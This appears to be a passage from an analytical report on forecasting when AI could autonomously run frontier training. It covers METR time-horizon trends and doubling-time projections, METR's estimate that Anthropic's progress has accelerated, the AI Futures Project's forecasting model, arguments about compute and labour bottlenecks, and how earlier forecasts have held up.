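Claude Opus 4.6, for example, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a gentle slope, with k roughly 0.6. On the same curve, the model would succeed at 30% of 48-hour tasks but would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 20 seconds or less.

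The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work alone. Agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than humans.

### Values and doubling times

The table gives 50% horizons for some leading models. The first three values are from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the fourth is from METR's later data, as listed in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

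| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 |

The first three values predate a March 2026 correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the true rise is probably a little steeper. Even without adjusting for this, the horizon doubled four times in 13 months.

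The doubling time depends on where the trend starts. METR calculates 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The doubling time also depends on the tasks. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), they added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

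### The projection formula

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a target is

time = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current).

A time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026 would have to grow 125-fold to reach 2,000 hours, about one person's working year. That is about seven doublings (log₂ 125 ≈ 7). At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours after 28 months, in mid-2028. At seven months per doubling, it would take 49 months, until spring 2030.

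Nobody knows how many hours of human work a frontier training run takes. A person-year is probably too low an estimate for the whole project, which combines the work of many teams, but it may be too high for repeating an earlier run from complete records. The table shows how the extrapolated date changes with the target task length.

| Target | Doublings needed | 89 days each | Four months each | Seven months each |
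|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (one person, one month) | 3.4 | January 2027 | Spring 2027 | Early 2028 |
| 2,000 hours (one person, one year) | 7.0 | Late 2027 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 20,000 hours (ten people, one year) | 10.3 | Autumn 2028 | Summer 2029 | Early 2032 |
| 200,000 hours (100 people, one year) | 13.6 | Mid-2029 | Autumn 2030 | Early 2034 |

Each tenfold increase in the target adds 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the four-month rate. The uncertainty in the starting value matters less. Starting from 8.5 hours instead of 16 delays every date in that column by under four months, and starting from 55 hours brings the dates forward by about seven months.

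These dates are for a 50% success rate, and a company risking hundreds of millions of dollars would want a higher one. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio holds for later models, requiring 80% success has the same effect as making the task ten times longer, and the 2,000-hour task moves to summer 2029 or early 2032. Requiring 99% on the same curve would add about 11 doublings to the original seven, which gives early 2032 even if horizons double every four months. This last estimate is very rough. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

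The formula also assumes that the doubling time stays the same. If the first doubling takes four months, seven doublings would take 28 months under that assumption, 21 if each took 10% less time than the one before, and 38 if each took 10% longer. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but AI that speeds up its own development could change the pattern.

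### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best public evidence of such a change is the independent assessment of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks on it, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model use.

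METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave factors between 1.1 and 2.9. The factor was 1.4 when all developers' models were included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

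METR guesses that AI's help accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this estimate. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions mentioned earlier include METR's reasons for crediting AI. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the analysis of possible bottlenecks is missing too.

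METR's judgement still deserves some weight, partly because it has criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In its review of the company's February 2026 risk report, METR found that a staff survey on AI use showed little about the level of risk, because the sample was small and people are bad at estimating such effects. METR was again more cautious than the company in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

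A twofold acceleration would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to the assessment, divides progress into growth in training compute and growth in the efficiency of methods. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast to double the total:

(1 + 3) / (1 + 1) = 2.

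Efficiency gains need both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, so that the rate of improvement is proportional to √(labour × compute), then tripling that rate with the same compute takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs, Cotra estimates that it initially took four to nine times the labour, and guesses that this has since risen to about ten times because the easiest improvements are made first. Small changes in the assumptions of this simple model change the answer a lot.

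If growth in the time horizon sped up by the same factor, the doubling time would fall from four months to two, and the projected date for a 2,000-hour task would move from mid-2028 to spring 2027. But the index covers one company's scores on many kinds of test, and nobody has shown that the ability to manage long training projects is improving at the same pace.

### Clean tasks and messy work

The tasks behind both measures have clear instructions and answers that a program can score, while much of the work in a frontier run has neither. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests do. The November update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

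Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons on real work are far shorter than benchmarks suggest. Converting general benchmark scores into time horizons gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026, while the corresponding figures from work inside OpenAI and Google are about 12 and 9 minutes. Part of this gap comes from comparing the best model anywhere with the models those companies used. When the same models are compared, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times the work-based one for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation, not a direct measurement.

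OpenAI's success rates on delegated research tasks, given earlier, allow a rough check. In October, its agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. A logistic curve through the midpoints of those two ranges gives a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, close to Naam's figure. The same calculation for March gives 51 minutes and 13 minutes. The 50% horizon on real work therefore doubled about every five months, similar to the trend on METR's tasks, while the 80% horizon rose by only three minutes. These results are suggestive at best, because each curve uses only two points and the mix of tasks changed.

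METR answers the general objection by pointing to similar exponential trends it has found in other fields, at different levels. If only the level differs, the projected date moves later by a fixed amount. A horizon 33 times shorter needs five more doublings, which take 20 months at the four-month rate. Starting from 2.2 hours in October 2026 and doubling every five months, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030.

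The flat 80% horizon is harder to dismiss, though it may partly reflect the tasks, since some real research tasks are impossible or badly described. If 15% of the tasks are like this, an agent must complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so the measured 80% horizon could stay short however good the agent became.

### A test that models have nearly outgrown

Since May 2026 METR has warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the version 1.1 tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those. The longest takes about 30 hours, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Once a model completes most of the long tasks, the estimated task length at which it succeeds half the time depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) acknowledged in March that its results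 were becoming more sensitive to such modeling choices.

A projection can tolerate considerable error in the horizons if the growth rate is right. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error of that size is about 1.2 doublings, or five months at the four-month doubling time.

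METR may have hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the measured growth rate. Stronger people would have finished faster, making long tasks look shorter than they are and recent progress look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

The longer tasks in the November update should raise the ceiling, but a person would have to work for a year on a 2,000-hour task to establish the human time. Projections to that length will therefore rest on much shorter tasks for the foreseeable future.

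### Whether a training run is one long task

METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into independent pieces, so solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Much of a frontier training run can be split up, including many of the small experiments and data checks, so agents might do most of the work well before their time horizon reaches 2,000 hours.

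Splitting a long project into pieces helps more when someone can check each piece. Suppose a 2,000-hour project consists of 125 pieces of 16 hours, and an agent has an independent 50% chance of getting each one right. The chance of getting them all right in one pass is practically zero. But if a reliable test catches every failure and the agent can try again, it needs on average only about 250 attempts to complete all the pieces.

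Real failures are less random than that. On tasks near its time horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. At that rate, about 40 of the 125 pieces would stay unsolved no matter how many times the agent tried. The decisions that connect the pieces, such as whether a scaling test justifies the full run, are also the hardest to check.

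Some people expect agents to progress quickly to longer projects once they can plan and correct their own mistakes, because a model that can manage a project of several weeks should also manage one of several months. A commenter on Todd's essay objects that a junior developer who can complete a multi-week feature alone isn't necessarily ready to lead a project with a million lines of code. The comparison seems apt for frontier training, where senior work is largely setting direction and deciding what to abandon.

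### Larger models and faster progress

The horizon doubled about every four months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, then about every two and a half months between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview. The apparent acceleration may just be because Mythos Preview is a much larger model. Todd notes that it costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it could be about five times the size. If Anthropic increased its training compute unusually fast for this one model, it may not be able to repeat the jump.

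The same question applies to Anthropic's assessment. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph with a one-time jump at Mythos and a milder acceleration afterwards, to 1.63 times the earlier rate, which also fits the data quite well. Mowshowitz argues that a jump alone can explain the scores of the public models but not those of the unreleased models in METR's data. The two readings are fairly close, since both include a real acceleration, and there are too few models to tell whether the factor is 1.6 or 1.9.

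What "twice as fast" means depends on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that no measure of AI ability has equally spaced units like degrees Celsius, so one extra point may stand for a large improvement in one part of an index and a small one in another. Time horizons at least use hours for both the current value and the target. The projection still assumes that going from 1,000 hours to 2,000 is no harder for developers than going from one hour to two, and no agent has yet been tested on tasks anywhere near that long.

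## Forecasts of autonomous frontier training

Forecasters who extrapolate from trends disagree about dates partly because they have chosen very different milestones. AI companies also disagree about what counts as AI improving itself. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some use the phrase for any contribution by AI to the next model, while others reserve it for AI that does all the work autonomously.

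### The forecasts and their milestones

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made the forecast that most closely describes an autonomous frontier training run. In May, Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 455* that there was about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". He put the chance for 2027 at 30% and did not expect it in 2026. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he describes telling a system to make a better version of itself, after which it "just goes off and does that completely autonomously". The forecast is about what a model will be able to do, so it could come true even if no company lets a model train its successor.

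Clark's evidence comes from public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. Like Anthropic, Clark sees AI development as mostly engineering, and thinks AI can now do most of it. The probability for 2027 is lower because research also needs some creativity, which Clark thought AI had not yet shown in a major way. The 60% is an informed judgement rather than a calculation from the benchmark scores, and Clark has a stake in the outcome.

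OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, gave that date in October 2025. OpenAI wants the researcher to work under human supervision, so the company could meet its target while people still approve and direct every frontier training run. It has not published a probability of meeting the target.

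The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group mentioned earlier, uses three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

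The second is the closest to autonomous frontier training, but it compares two research teams and doesn't require any model to complete a training run alone. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast on 10 November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

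Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, built a much simpler model with eight parameters. METR published its forecast in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its panel forecast when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records).

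| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | A frontier model can train its successor autonomously | About 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated AI researcher, under supervision | Target of March 2028 |
| METR (Kwa) | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 |
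| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Medians of 2050 and 2047 |

The last two rows describe similar milestones, so the difference of about two decades is a real disagreement. Neither date contradicts Clark's forecast, because AI could train its successor years before it outperforms every kind of lawyer and accountant, especially if learning those jobs requires data that is hard to collect.

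The AI Futures Project also bases its dates on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows development, which may not hold. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

### A forecasting model step by step

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced the most detailed public model, which has 33 parameters by Kwa's count. The group revised it in August 2026. In outline, it works like this:

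1. The forecaster enters how much AI currently speeds up programmers at AI companies (the coding uplift), how fast that is growing, and the expected growth in computing power and human staff.
2. The model combines the work of human programmers and AI agents into one total for coding labour. AI's share grows until the Automated Coder milestone.
3. Coding labour and computing power together determine how many experiments the company can run.
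4. Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the company learns from each one. AI improves at this too.
5. What the company learns makes its training methods more efficient. More efficient methods and more training compute produce better models, which raise both coding labour and research taste, and the cycle repeats.

The August version added a delay to the last step. The company has to train a new model before it benefits from a better training method, which makes a very sudden acceleration less likely.

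The AI Futures Project also describes a short version for the first milestone that anyone can work out by hand. Let u be the coding uplift, so that u = 2 means programmers work twice as fast. If u − 1 doubles every d months, then

months to Automated Coder = d × log₂[(u at the milestone − 1) / (u now − 1)].

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, estimated in August that the current uplift was 2, the doubling time was five months, and the required uplift was 20. These estimates give 5 × log₂(19/1) = 21 months, or May 2028. The table changes one estimate at a time.

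| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift needed is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift is 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time is 10 months | 42 | Early 2030 |

Changing the uplift needed barely moves the date, but the other two inputs can move it by years, and both are poorly known. The value of 4 is the average that Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey. The value of 1.04 comes from the low end of a METR experiment that probably underestimated the effect, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 3.5-month doubling time relies on two Anthropic surveys, which gave 1.25 and, seven months later, 4. The growth between them is uncertain because the first figure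 is a median among heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean.

A parameter in the earlier version, which relied on time horizons, mattered far more. It set whether each doubling of the horizon would be easier or harder to achieve than the last. Kwa found that changing this parameter alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Partly for this reason, the group now gives coding uplift the most weight, though it still uses time horizons and AI companies' revenue as alternative methods. All three methods gave similar dates in August, but the forecasters acknowledge that they may have unconsciously chosen inputs that fitted their existing views.

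### Why the November forecast moved

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The main reason for the change in November was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI (80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

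The group then kept only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. In these futures, the median arrival date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. The date is later if the futures must also match an estimated 1.2-fold speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations, such as extrapolating the share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

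This procedure depends heavily on one uncertain number. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3, in which case AI's contribution on the same scale would be about 1.2. A model that gave the observed result less than a 4% chance may also be wrong in other ways that filtering its simulations doesn't correct. The group calls its analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary. The agreement between its methods is weaker support than it appears, since several rely on the same METR report or on Anthropic's accounts of its own work.

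### The bottleneck argument

Many people doubt that AI can speed up research so much while some of the work still proceeds at its old pace. Suppose a share s of the work cannot be sped up and AI makes the rest k times faster. Then

total speed-up = 1 / [s + (1 − s)/k],

which can never exceed 1/s. Take a company that needs 200 days to produce a new model, 100 of them for the main training run. If AI does everything else ten times faster, the whole process takes 110 days, a speed-up of 1.8. If everything else took no time at all, the process would still take 100 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.

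One reply is that s can shrink, because more efficient training methods could shorten the training run and agents may learn to do tasks that now need people. Another is that the formula is based on a fixed list of tasks. When one kind of work takes less time, people can do more of it and less of something else. For example, a researcher might run ten quick tests instead of spending a week deciding which one to run.

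Kwa tested this second reply in July 2026 with a figure from Anthropic, whose contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI speeds up only that half. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, an eightfold rise would be impossible. Code output could at most double, because the other work would then take up all of the researchers' time.

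Kwa therefore used a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which more of one input can partly make up for less of another:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

With eight times the code and the same amount of other work, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5 = 2.83. This estimate barely changes with how well code is assumed to replace other work. If code replaces it poorly, the eightfold rise implies that AI has sped up coding enormously and freed a lot of time, and if code replaces it well, the extra code adds more to output.

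The analysis's weak point is its assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. In an earlier METR experiment, programmers who could use AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on comparable tasks. Dividing the eightfold rise in code by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and a speed-up of 2.1. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that the code might be 1.5 times as wordy and half of it nearly worthless, which would reduce the speed-up to 1.6. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it. The analysis is fairly good evidence against a strict bottleneck between coding and other work, but not against a bottleneck elsewhere.

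### Computing power for experiments

Computing power is the most likely bottleneck. An agent that thinks of ten times as many experiments still needs GPUs to run them, and in the four-agent Athanor campaign the GPUs were almost never idle for lack of work from the agents. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may matter more as other obstacles shrink.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has suggested a rough formula:

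research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (growth in experiment compute)^0.45.

If compute stays the same, making researchers 2.83 times as fast, Kwa's figure, would speed up research by a factor of 1.77. Doubling the speed of research would require researchers to work 3.5 times as fast, and making them 100 times as fast would speed it up by a factor of only about 13. If labour is a worse substitute for compute than this, the speed-ups would be even smaller.

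Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, uses this argument against the November forecast. METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of Anthropic's acceleration, but it did not rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. If experiment compute had grown at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be about 1.24 times as fast, roughly a third of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli considers above-trend growth very likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more GPUs.

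Tadepalli also doubts the speed-ups that Anthropic's staff report, which reached 12-fold in an informal poll in October. By Greenblatt's formula, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar choice, and the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to use the latest models instead of GPT-5.2. By the same formula, that implies a labour speed-up of only (1/0.7)^(0.45/0.55), or about 1.3.

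This is a clever check on self-reports, because people probably find it easier to judge a trade than to estimate a speed-up multiple. But GPT-5.2 is already a useful coding model, so the 1.3 figure excludes any speed-up it provides. The answers also come from OpenAI, while METR's estimate is about Anthropic.

The main reply to the compute argument is that better researchers need fewer experiments. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with 2.3 times less compute. If that advantage applied to all of a company's research, it would be equivalent to having 2.3 times the compute and would make research about 1.45 times as fast. It is unknown whether it does, because those tasks used one GPU and frontier research includes scaling tests that need a lot of compute however well someone chooses them.

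Both arguments concern how fast research advances, not whether an agent can carry out a training run. A shortage of GPUs would delay a Superhuman AI Researcher if reaching that level takes many more discoveries, but it would do less to stop a company from giving an agent a cluster and the company's existing training recipe. The bottlenecks are therefore a stronger objection to the AI Futures Project's dates than to Clark's.

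Tadepalli's other main objection is that faster AI research is weak evidence of how soon AI will match experts in every field, because progress in other fields may depend on data from outside AI research.

### Forecasts that have come due

No prominent forecast of a fully autonomous frontier run has come due. The closest goal that has is OpenAI's automated research intern, planned for September 2026, which the company says it achieved. OpenAI defined the goal and measured the result itself, and in October its agents still finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. eWeek describes the result as a layer of parallel workers around human researchers. OpenAI met the goal only in a loose sense, which suggests that it may also interpret "automated AI researcher" generously in 2028.

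Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at around 6% under a more precise definition. The prediction will probably fail, because the date is very close and none of Anthropic's development work had reached the top level of automation in August.

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised this to 75%. By August the group's range was 70% to 90%. The prediction that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026 clearly failed.

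That is a good record for such a detailed scenario, but the group's forecasts have been unstable. Its December 2025 model put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland thought an old personal estimate of 2030 for a similar milestone looked better than the 2028 date from the group's earlier model. Three months later, Lifland expected the more advanced Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Updating on new evidence is sensible, but changes this large suggest the next forecast could also differ by years.

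Most other forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with results. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best score had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median predicted date for AI solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium Prize problem, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September with a computer-checked proof. This result also weakens Clark's reason for expecting less in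 2027.

Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what leaders promise in six months takes six to 18 months. Some of the forecasts that underestimated progress came from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which is a reason to suspect that the panel's dates near 2050 are too late. But Todd's examples are mostly benchmarks and revenue. Forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output, and a milestone that covers every office occupation may be more like those effects than like benchmarks or revenue.

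Clark also made a smaller, more easily checked prediction in May that a model below the frontier would train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. The Athanor campaign in October covered only post-training, and its agents were far more capable than the small model they produced. To fulfil the prediction, an agent would also have to do the pretraining and produce a model that can replace it.
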